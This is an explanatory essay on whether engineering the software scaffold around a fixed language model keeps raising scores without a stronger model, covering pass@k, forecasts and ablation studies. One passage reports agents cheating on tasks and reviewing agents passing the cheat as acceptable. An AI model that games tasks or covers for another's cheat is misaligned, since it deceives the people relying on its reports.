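# Whether scaffolding gains saturate without stronger base models

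## What a scaffold is and what saturation would mean

A scaffold is the software that turns a trained model into a working system. It consists of the model's instructions, tools and memory, the checks on its output, and the code that connects these parts. A better scaffold can raise a model's scores without any change to the model. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether these gains soon saturate, after which only a stronger model brings more, or whether years of engineering around the same model would keep producing them. The answer affects what would happen if progress in training slowed or stopped, because scaffold work could continue.

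### The model and its weights

A large language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token it produces depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data and, in later stages, score well on tasks. Running the trained model is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

On its own, such a model has no memory from one call to the next and no loop, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models. The model answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to run a command, but another program, which is part of the scaffold, has to execute it.

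"Harness" is more common than "scaffold" in work from 2026, and writers who use both words disagree on the difference. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product around it. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that calls the model. In the broad sense, both words mean everything except the model. "Base model" also has two meanings. In a training lab it means a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, but in arguments over scaffolds it usually means the finished model inside the scaffold, for which "underlying model" is clearer.

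### One pass through the agent loop

An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, Codex assembles a prompt for the model from general instructions, a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and finally the user's request.

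The model reads all this and outputs a tool call, a structured request to run the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The model can then use the file's text to output the next tool call, such as an edit. The cycle repeats until the output contains no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place.

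The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex resends the entire history every time, and the prompt grows with each round. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, so its history can exceed this limit. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

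### The parts of a scaffold

How much of this is essential? de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues for four elements that are each necessary and together sufficient: the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the context window, and at least one control that doesn't depend on the model's obedience. Barbaste and colleagues went through the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, takes about 100 lines of Python; the largest run to around a million. Part by part, the range looks like this:

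| Part | What it does | Bare form | Elaborate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Give the model its role, task and rules | One template | Standing instructions that a project's owner writes and the scaffold loads every session |
| Tools | Let the model read files, run commands, search the web | A command shell | 43 separate tools in Claude Code |
| Context management | Decides what enters the context window | Append everything | Automatic summaries when the window fills up |
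| Memory | Carries information from one session to the next | Nothing beyond the session's own history | Notes that the agent writes and maintains for later sessions |
| Sub-agents | Work on a piece of the task in a context window of their own and report back | None | Sub-agents that start further sub-agents |
| Retries and checks | Catch failures, try again, decide when to stop | Limits on cost and number of steps | A test suite that must pass before the run ends |

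A verifier is anything that checks whether an attempt is right, such as a test suite, a mathematical proof checker, or another model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, warns its users that without a verifier, only the agent decides whether it has finished.

### What a fixed model allows and forbids

A fixed model is one whose weights no longer change. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the improvement of its scaffold as an optimisation problem. With M for the model, H for the scaffold and J(M, H) for the average score over a set of tasks, the engineer looks for

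max over H of J(M, H), with M held constant.

Any part of H may change. We can add new prompts, new tools, or a database of facts that postdate the training. We can also use more inference compute, the computation that goes into running a model rather than training it, by making ten attempts instead of one or writing out longer reasoning before each step. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that these changes are quick to make and undo. They also carry no risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills that further training can cause. Fine-tuning, which means more training on a smaller body of data, changes M, so it is not allowed, however little it costs.

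Older work drew the line elsewhere. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) groups everything that happens after initial training as "post-training enhancements". These include chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to work step by step and needs no training, and Toolformer, a model fine-tuned with about 0.1% of its original training compute to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Only the prompting would be open to someone with a fixed model. The paper also defines a useful unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score using a technique, and would have needed compute C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have.

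Some systems blur the distinction between changing the scaffold and changing the model. In SEAL, which *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) discusses, a model writes its own fine-tuning data, so the scaffold's output makes a lasting change to the weights and the model is no longer fixed. Checking whether the weights changed is a safer test than the rule in *SIA* (2026), which tries both kinds of change and proposes that scaffolds alter how an agent searches while weight updates alter what the model knows. One of *SIA*'s examples of knowledge gained through the weights is a step that rounds estimated counts to non-negative whole numbers, which a programmer could quickly have added to the scaffold.

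The definition of a scaffold has to exclude the choice of model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts that choice as part of the harness. On that definition, switching to a better model would be a scaffold improvement, so we could not ask whether scaffolding gains saturate without better models. Help from a stronger model is harder to classify. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model's weights never change, so its gains are gains for a fixed model. But the strongest model in the world could not get this kind of help, because there would be no stronger model to build its scaffold.

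### Pass@1, pass@k and ten tasks

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k, also known as coverage, is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so it takes repeated runs to estimate pass@k. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who ran each task n = 200 times, counted the successes c, and computed

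1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n recorded ones are all failures.

Suppose a model in some scaffold solves four out of ten tasks 90% of the time, three 20% of the time, and three never. (Chen and colleagues report a similarly wide spread, with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three programming problems.) Pass@1 is (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0) / 10, which is 42%. Given ten attempts at each task, the model is almost certain to solve the four easy ones. It has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of solving each of the three middling tasks, and it still never solves the last three, so pass@10 is about 67%. A thousand attempts would bring the figure closer to 70%, but no number of attempts would raise it above that.

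Applying the formula to the average success rate, 42%, instead of to each task would predict more than 99% coverage for ten attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this shortcut overstates coverage whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and that the true curve levels off at the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving.

Coverage also overstates the performance of a system that can't recognise its own correct answers. Without a verifier, systems commonly return the most frequent answer. Suppose that on each of the three middling tasks, one wrong answer turns up more than 20% of the time. With enough votes, the system then always solves the four easy tasks but never the middling ones, so it scores 40%, slightly worse than a single attempt. Bay and Yearick use the term "identifiability gap" for the difference between what a model can produce and what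 it can pick out as correct.

### Three meanings of saturation

Retrying can't raise the score in the example above 70%, even with cleverer sampling. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) gives a bound for any method that rearranges a model's attempts without changing each attempt's chance of success, p. Under that bound, k attempts solve a task with probability at most k times p. A sampler that never solved the same task twice could solve the three middling tasks in five tries, but the three impossible tasks have a p of zero, so no number of tries would solve them.

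A scaffold can do more than retry, though, and the ceiling depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked the nationality of a film's director but may search only once. If the agent has to look up both the director's name and their nationality, no number of attempts will be enough, because the second search needs the name from the first. With two searches, the task may become easy. Kim and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which an agent failed a question in all 128 runs but answered it correctly in 122 of 128 after a change of scaffold.

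A hard ceiling on scaffolding in general would have to hold for every scaffold anyone could write, which is much harder to establish. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* posits such a ceiling, set by the weights, and identifies the decisive experiment as fixing the weights and varying the scaffold at scale, but its data don't include that experiment. Even showing that a task never succeeds is hard, because a task with a success rate of 0.005 produces no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time, and so looks impossible.

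The returns to effort can become too small to justify more work while performance is still well below any ceiling. In the ten-task example, the second attempt adds about 8 percentage points, while attempts eleven to twenty together add fewer than 3. Real benchmarks often have a longer tail of difficult tasks, and the decline can be slow. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one fixed model went from 15.9% with a single sample to 56% with 250. But the rise was often roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size took several times as many samples as the one before. An engineer's hours probably follow a similar curve, since engineers fix the common and obvious failures first. Saturation in this sense is the point after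 which more scaffold work on a fixed model adds little or nothing. Where that point falls depends partly on how much a few more solved tasks are worth.

People also say that scaffolding saturates when they mean that newer models make old scaffolds redundant. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and self-checking into the weights, and *AI4AI at Test-Time* reports that scaffolding has less room to help as the model inside gets stronger. Suppose a new model solves nine of the ten tasks 95% of the time and the tenth never. Its pass@1 is 85.5% and its pass@10 is 90%. Retrying added about 25 points to the old model's score but adds less than 5 to the new one's. The old model still reaches 67% with ten attempts and a good verifier, though it is no longer the best choice. Seeing this with every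 release could easily lead someone to conclude that scaffolding stops producing gains, but the newer model's scores are not evidence of how much further work on the old model's scaffold would add. If no newer model comes, nothing makes that scaffold redundant.

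## The case that gains run out without a better model

Further work on a scaffold may bring very little, even if no newer model makes it redundant. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued for an economic version of this view in June 2025. Two guests from Anthropic had told him that AI would automate white-collar work within about five years even if AI progress stalled. If progress did stall, Patel answered, "I think <25% of white collar employment goes away." The figure is a guess, but he gave a detailed reason for keeping it low.

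### Learning on the job

Patel had spent, by his own estimate, more than a hundred hours building small tools around language models for his show. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts, suggested clips and drafted essays with him, and he rated their work at five out of ten. What bothered him more was that they stayed at five. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He could improve the models only by rewriting their instructions, which in his experience achieved nothing comparable. Set out in steps, his argument is:

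1. Most white-collar jobs depend heavily on skills and context that people pick up while doing the job.
2. A model with fixed weights carries experience from one session to the next only through what someone, or the model itself, writes down.
3. Written notes can't carry most of that skill.
4. So no scaffold will turn a fixed model into a replacement for most employees.

Patel argues for the third step by analogy with a saxophone teacher who lets a student make one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake, and gives written notes to the next student, who has never played. He thinks nobody will learn to play from the notes, however good they become. He had also seen models lose what they had picked up while working with him. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and became useful once it had his rewrites to go on, but the next session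 started from nothing. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that they had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the session summary.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives further support for the first step. At a dinner, a biologist said that part of her work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this overlooks how much training the job would take, because each lab prepares its slides differently, the next small task would need another training run, and a job involves a hundred such tasks a day. He dismissed as "cope" the idea that AI is spreading slowly only because new technology always does. He wrote that continual learning, meaning learning from experience in use, might take another 5 to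 10 years to reach human level. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a serious problem.

By June 2026 Patel had conceded, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that companies can train common white-collar tasks into a model, and that their revenue shows how much this is worth. His doubts are about jobs whose daily problems lie far from the training data. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he considers whether a model could keep its first six months of work in its context window, but objects that this takes too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses 320 kilobytes for each token of context, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. He wants the learning to go back into the weights, and still doubts that notes can replace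 this, writing in a footnote: "I just don't think you can accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes."

If Patel is right, the outlook for a fixed model is worse than his 25% estimate implies. In the stall he describes, companies can still collect more data and train on it. A model with fixed weights can't add anything its training data lacked to those weights, and its context window can't grow much either. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that models may get worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on.

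Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, commented on Patel's essay that he too was sceptical of massive white-collar automation without further AI progress, but he accepted only part of Patel's reasoning. He thought that simple fine-tuning would probably solve the podcast tasks, and that most useful work faced a different main obstacle. In software engineering, he wrote in mid-2025, models couldn't match a person who had three hours, typically because they were bad agents or "generally dumb/confused". Better notes wouldn't fix that, so this argument holds even if the saxophone analogy fails. It does depend on how confused the models are, which has changed since then.

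### Replies to Patel

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the analogy, asking whether it still holds if the notes run to millions of tokens, the student can write and run programs, and the teacher can return the student to the same mental state as often as he likes. He was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. The skill would then be in the program, so the model would never have to learn it. For Patel's other complaints, he suggested starting each session with examples of Patel's rewritten paragraphs and explaining an optimisation in a comment beside the code. He hadn't tested these fixes, and he said he didn't know whether the code comments would work yet. A program also helps only where someone can specify the skill, which is easier for a saxophone part than for an audience's taste.

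He is more persuasive about effort. A hundred hours is far less than employers invest in new staff, who in many jobs take years to pay for themselves. Companies have good reason not to invest that much in a model they expect to replace within months. If models stopped improving, that reason would disappear, so the tools Patel built in his spare hours may be a poor guide to what people would build around a model they expected to keep.

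Another reply was that AI could displace more than 25% of current jobs at its existing capability. This is compatible with Patel's estimate, which is about total employment, since displaced workers may find other jobs. The proposed method is to fine-tune a model repeatedly, first for legal work, then for one country's law, then for one firm and its departments. This is a fair answer to Patel, because the stall he describes allows fine-tuning. But each step changes the model's weights, so the reply doesn't show what scaffolding alone could do.

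Some critics disputed other parts of the argument. Rohit, whom Zvi quotes, asked whether large economic effects need humanlike labour at all, or only new workflows that suit the labour models already provide. If new workflows are enough, better scaffolds could add a great deal to a fixed model even if it could not replace most employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly disputed the date. He gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, against Patel's 2032, because he expected AI coders to speed up the research. His forecast depends on better models, so it does not contradict the claim that gains stall without them.

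### The same model in every role

Gains may also run out because a scaffold relies on its model for judgment. The scaffold's ordinary code does only what its programmer foresaw, so it calls the model whenever a task needs thought. If the planner, worker and reviewer are all the same model, they share its false beliefs and bad habits. Extra roles can catch mistakes that vary from one call to the next, but they tend to miss those the model makes consistently.

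Suppose a worker gets 20% of its steps wrong, and a reviewer misses 20% of errors whatever their cause. Then 4% of the steps stay wrong. But if every error comes from a false belief that the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses them all, and 20% of the steps stay wrong.

Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) describes failures of this kind in large scaffolds. Agents become convinced of something false, such as that a task is impossible. Sometimes one agent cheats on a task and every agent that inspects the work passes it, claiming that the cheat is acceptable or can't be removed. Adding a person can help a lot, even one who knows little about the project, which suggests that the team lacks a member who thinks differently.

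The argument is weaker if the scaffold can use several models with different flaws, and weaker still where tests check the work. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, explains that a model can write a test suite and then use huge amounts of computation to improve its program until the tests pass. A failing test can reveal an error even when the model believes its code is correct. He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The model's judgment still mattered, because the code was poor and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to keep going.

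### Easy gains and missing abilities

If engineers fix the most common failures first, later scaffold work should help less, and some comparisons suggest that the gains shrink early. The Latent Space newsletter's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) cites a finding by METR, which measures what AI agents can do, that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex don't beat a basic scaffold. When Greenblatt varied the prompts and settings of his own scaffold on large tasks, he found the results "surprisingly invariant".

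But he also found that basic scaffolds were not enough for tasks of that size, and he raised his estimate of the gains still available from better ones. He thinks scaffolding becomes quite important once a task would naturally fill at least a third of the model's context window. On METR's test tasks, he thinks the models' own limits are the main obstacle, although certain better scaffolds might make a moderately big difference. The gains from scaffolding a fixed model could therefore be close to saturation on short tasks but far from it on very large ones.

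Some scaffolds may not help until the model reaches a certain level. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, made this point about extra thinking time in a June 2025 interview with Latent Space, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and he doubted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would have gained much of anything from extended reasoning.

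Teams of agents may also need a base model above some threshold of capability. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* suggests that once agents can consistently do tasks of about 80 hours, manager agents might divide a project of any size among workers. According to Redwood Research, current models are bad at delegating. They give sub-agents overly specific instructions based on guesses, or assume knowledge that the sub-agents don't have. The Redwood post attributes this to training that hasn't prepared models for such large scaffolds, and a fixed model can't be trained further.

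A model that has already passed the threshold could keep gaining from larger and better-organised teams. Greenblatt's software projects suggest that current models have passed it for some kinds of work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes the success on the longest tasks mainly to how easily those tasks split into pieces. The commenter expects weaker results on work that would be hard to delegate to a giant team of people with little context.

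### When a better model replaces the scaffold

Brown is better known for claiming that "the ideal harness is no harness". Before OpenAI had reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, engineers built systems that made many calls to GPT-4o to get similar behaviour. The reasoning models needed only the question, and in many ways those systems made them worse. Brown told Latent Space that he expects today's scaffolds to be "washed away by scale" as well. Zhang (2026) recalls in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that in the first half of this decade, most people in the field expected scale to wash away any work except improving the model, though Zhang now disagrees.

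Boris Cherny, who leads engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, makes a similar argument. In *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview with Latent Space, he called the product "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model", though the 2026 version has dozens of tools and is hard to call thin. His team tried several ways of shortening long histories and settled on asking the model for a summary. He expected that users might need prompting skill for only a few more months, because "the bitter lesson always wins", a reference to Richard Sutton's claim that general methods which use more computation overtake systems built on human knowledge. Latent Space calls this camp "Big Model" and its opponents "Big Harness", and points out that each side sells what it promotes.

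The big-model claim is that new models make old scaffolds redundant, not that scaffolding saturates on a fixed model. Brown and Cherny expect that a newer model M′ in a bare scaffold H₀ will match or beat the old model M in the best scaffold H that anyone built for it:

J(M′, H₀) ≥ J(M, H).

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a year of scaffold work raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on a benchmark, and then a new model scores 65% with almost no scaffold. The engineers drop the old system, and nobody finds out whether a second year of work would have raised the old model's score to 62% or 80%.

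Brown himself doesn't seem to think that minds of a fixed quality soon run out of gains. In the same interview he compared today's AIs to cavemen, who were anatomically identical to the people who later built nuclear reactors and semiconductors. Thousands of years of cooperation and competition made the difference, and he thinks billions of AIs could build something similar. But the comparison supports fixed models less than it seems to, because each of those people had a brain that changed with experience. A civilisation of fixed models would have to do all its learning through records and tools, which Patel thinks can't pass on skill.

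The history of discarded scaffolds can't show whether gains run out without a better model, because hardly anyone has spent years improving a scaffold around the same model. Brown advises developers not to spend six months on something they may have to throw away six months later. Cherny's team builds for the model it expects in six months. In Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a transcript of a later interview, he says that no part of Claude Code is more than about six months old. This short-term approach makes sense only while better models keep arriving.

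## The case that engineering around a fixed model compounds

The optimists can't point to a long experiment on one model either, so they argue from economics and from the gains from single techniques. The economic argument comes from Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, the two Anthropic researchers Patel was answering. In their 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas said an AI able to step into a white-collar job was very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five. Bricken added that AI would automate white-collar tasks in that time even if progress stalled completely and people had to teach the model every task by hand.

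They reason that salaries for this work total far more than it would cost to collect data task by task. Douglas thought the algorithms of 2025 could learn the work given "enough of the right kinds of data", and he imagined training on "every screen in America". So in their scenario, research stalls but training continues. A company with a fixed model could collect the same data, but it would have to put what it learned into the scaffold, as worked examples, written procedures or tests.

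Changing only the scaffold can miss large gains. *SIA* compares scaffold changes alone with scaffold changes plus weight updates, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On LawBench, a legal benchmark, scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and adding weight updates raised it to 70.1%. On a task to make a program run faster, scaffold changes barely improved the score, while adding weight updates cut the running time by a further 92%.

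The economic half of the argument does apply to a fixed model, since expensive scaffold work can pay for itself if a company expects to keep the model. Bricken also thought that good prompting and scaffolding let models do much more than most users assume. His example was the journalist Kelsey Piper's long prompt for working out where a photo was taken, which includes instructions to form five hypotheses and give each a probability. He doubted the model would do as well without such a prompt, though he hadn't tested this.

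### Six levels of capability

In March 2026 a supporter of moratoriums on new data centres made a case that depends less on training. A moratorium would limit the computation available for new models, but a system's abilities also depend on much that happens outside training. The argument divides them into six levels:

| Level | What improves there | If the weights stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-training | What the model learns from internet-scale data | Stops |
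| 2. Post-training | How well it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant | Stops |
| 3. Inference scaling | Longer reasoning, more attempts | Continues if there are enough chips |
| 4. Agent scaffolds | Programs such as Claude Code and Codex | Continues |
| 5. Context | Prompts, retrieved documents, written guides to a workflow | Continues |
| 6. Digital environment | Data services, interfaces and workflows designed for agents | Continues |

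A moratorium would restrain the first three levels but have little effect on the others, where progress depends mostly on text files, ordinary code and ideas. Scaffolds are still new, and the same model gets very different scores with different ones. Early tests suggest that "skill files", guides that people write for a particular workflow, raise an agent's pass rate by about 16 percentage points. Jeremy Berman's automated search over prompts once achieved the top score on ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

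Verifiers could also be improved. Checking an answer often takes much less work than producing one, but people designed compilers, proof checkers and test suites for their own use, so better versions for agents may be possible. The sixth level is more speculative. Today, an agent that needs figures often searches the web and reads pages laid out for people. If a service returned the figures directly, the same model would have less to do and fewer chances to go wrong.

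Improvements at different levels can also make each other more valuable. In the earlier ten-task example, making ten attempts helped only with a verifier, and with only one attempt, there is nothing for a verifier to choose between. If many parts of a scaffold work this way, an engineer who has made ten improvements may gain more from the eleventh than a beginner would from making the same change first.

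The moratorium supporter doubted, though, that the gains would be so large. The biggest ones probably come first, and the total might be two or three times the model's effective capability, not ten. Testing new scaffolds takes inference compute, which a moratorium would make scarcer. Teams of agents may need smarter models, and the writer's own attempts to run such teams on software had brought limited success and a lot of chaos. The argument also assumes that existing data centres would still train one more generation of models, so it isn't purely a forecast for a fixed model.

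### Gains in units of training compute

"Two or three times" is hard to interpret without a unit. Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, which they estimated from published results instead of running experiments. The simplest way to estimate it is to find a smaller model that outperforms a larger one by using a technique. LATS, for example, is an agent scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, tests the code it writes and reflects on failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was more than 10.

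Where no such overtaking occurred, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In one set of maths results, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. A better way of training the verifier added 8 points, or 8/20 of that difference, so its gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

They sorted the techniques into five kinds, with examples like these:

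| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier rates 100 candidates | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
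| Data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Same |

Davidson and colleagues found that some techniques match the gains from 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only the extra training, not engineers' time or the higher cost of running the system, which was considerable for LATS and the verifier. Of the techniques in their summary that have an estimated gain, only LATS, chain of thought and few-shot prompting (putting a few solved examples in the prompt) needed no extra training.

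These figures also come from models that date from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since trained tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so an engineer today can't get those gains again. Some of the estimates were probably too high even then. The chain-of-thought estimate compared a small model with a much larger one that was undertrained for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

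### A forecast of tenfold gains a year

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn such estimates into a trend. They wanted to know how dangerous an open or stolen model might become as people kept finding better ways to use it. They first reduced each gain to a guess at its value on an "average task". For chain of thought they settled on about 3, between the original figure of over 9 and the roughly 1.5 that newer models had shown on several tasks. They then estimated a total for each of the five kinds of technique, ranked the totals from largest to smallest, and combined them as

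total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

This method counts the largest total in full and uses shrinking exponents to discount the rest for overlap. By this measure, the combined gain grew about tenfold a year. Other plausible discounts gave growth of about 4 to 40 times a year.

Much of that growth came from training. The last totals in their table are 169 for data techniques, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000. Prompting and scaffolding, the two kinds that need no training, give about 440 alone. That would still be very large, but Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take their numbers too seriously. Many of the inputs were guesses, researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their methods do best, and newer techniques often used more inference compute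 than older ones.

Diminishing returns on a fixed model would also be hard to see in this trend, because researchers developed the techniques on a succession of models and moved on to techniques that suit bigger ones. Lifland and colleagues did expect diminishing returns. They thought it practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming with such techniques, which by their estimate limits GPT-2's gain on that task to less than a factor of 10,000. If the gain grew tenfold each year, GPT-2 would reach that limit in less than four years. They recommended that future forecasts mostly track raw performance instead.

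### When gains multiply

Suppose three techniques each improve a model as much as 5 times the training compute would. Used together, they could match 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times the compute, or still only about 5 times.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and each fivefold increase in training compute would let it solve ten more. One technique fixes ten tasks on which the agent can't find the right file, a second fixes ten on which it forgets an instruction, and a third fixes ten on which it submits code without running it. Together they raise the score to 70, which would otherwise take three fivefold increases in compute, or 125 times as much. If all three techniques instead fix the same ten tasks, the score stops at 50, and the gain is equivalent to five times the compute. The 0.6 discount in the forecast would put the gain between these, at about 23 times.

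On this scale, gains that multiply when measured in training compute only add when measured in points. This is weaker than the usual sense of compounding, in which earlier gains make later ones larger or faster. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that extra inference usually helps only with the task at hand. With a fixed model, the system may have to repeat the same search for the next task unless the scaffold saves the result. Automated scaffold search could then use the saved results to find further improvements.

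Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains fall well below the product of the individual gains, but had too little data to check. Their one cumulative example is the coding system AlphaCode, where six techniques added in succession, most of them changes to training, raised the solve rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. The combined gain was about 6, roughly what a single technique in their survey typically achieved.

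Lifland and colleagues found a contrasting case, in which two methods together gained slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, LATS added 39 points to GPT-3.5's score, and ReAct, a simpler method that alternates reasoning with actions, added 9. Together they added 49. These gains were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 400 and 4 separately, and by about 1,850 together. The compute multiples are less reliable than the point gains because they come from a line through only two models.

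### Tests of combined techniques

Newer experiments test combinations directly. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of overlap. In its experiments, GPT-5.2 translated 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with every combination of three tools. Without tools, it translated 19.75% faithfully. Used alone, feedback from the Lean compiler added 41.5 points, a search tool for looking up definitions added 13.25, and drafts from a specialised model added 4.75. If the tools had fixed different failures, all three together would have added 59.5 points. They added 40.75, slightly less than compiler feedback alone.

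The compiler's error messages already contain much of the information the search tool can find. Search added about 12 points without the compiler and about 1 with it, but it also cut the number of compiler runs by almost 30%. A technique that no longer raises the score can still reduce the compute each attempt needs, which leaves room for more attempts.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) reports a similar overlap among techniques tested with GPT-5.5. On 52 tasks, several techniques each solved two to five more than a control, but the full set solved only five more, the same as the best single technique. With one run per setting, differences this small could partly be luck.

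Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that the gains from separate scaffold parts added up only partly. They added parts to a minimal scaffold on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch. With the model Qwen3.7-Max, file tools raised the score by 4.57 points and sub-agents designed for the task raised it by 5.91. Using every part raised it by 7.37, which is more than either gain but less than their sum of 10.48. However, the full version also included context compression, which lowered the score by 4.86 points when added by itself, so the combination might have come closer to the sum without it.

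Parts can complement each other too. In *Asclepius* (2026), a study of agents for clinical work, the full system did better on critical actions and timeliness than any version with only one of its three main parts. *Harness^2* (2026) instead removes parts from a finished scaffold, which had raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 72.4 to 80.8 on a set of coding, web and office tasks. Removing the scaffold's skill files lowered the score by 5.3 points and removing its prompt changes lowered it by 1.5, so neither was redundant.

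Adding parts can also make a system worse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection, mostly on small or older models. In every setting, some smaller set matched or beat all five. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, tools alone scored 0.233 and the full set 0.177. Most of the added parts were extra instructions, which may be more than a small model can handle. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in the study, the full set did no harm but added almost nothing to tools alone.

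Liu also found that a part that hurts performance in one combination can help in another. *AgentSpec* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, finds that performance depends more on how the parts fit together than on how good each one is. An engineer who tries one change at a time could therefore conclude that a scaffold has saturated when two changes together would still improve it.

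Some evidence suggests that the gains from different scaffolds only partly overlap. According to *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the best scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini fixed many of the same easy cases but different hard ones. A combination of them could solve more tasks than any one alone, if their parts don't interfere.

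## How much scaffolds change the scores of current models

Experiments that add or remove single parts of a scaffold show how the gains from those parts combine. In 2026 several groups instead swapped the whole scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. Some found gaps of 25 points or more between scaffolds, while others found that switching scaffolds changed the results about as much as rerunning the same one.

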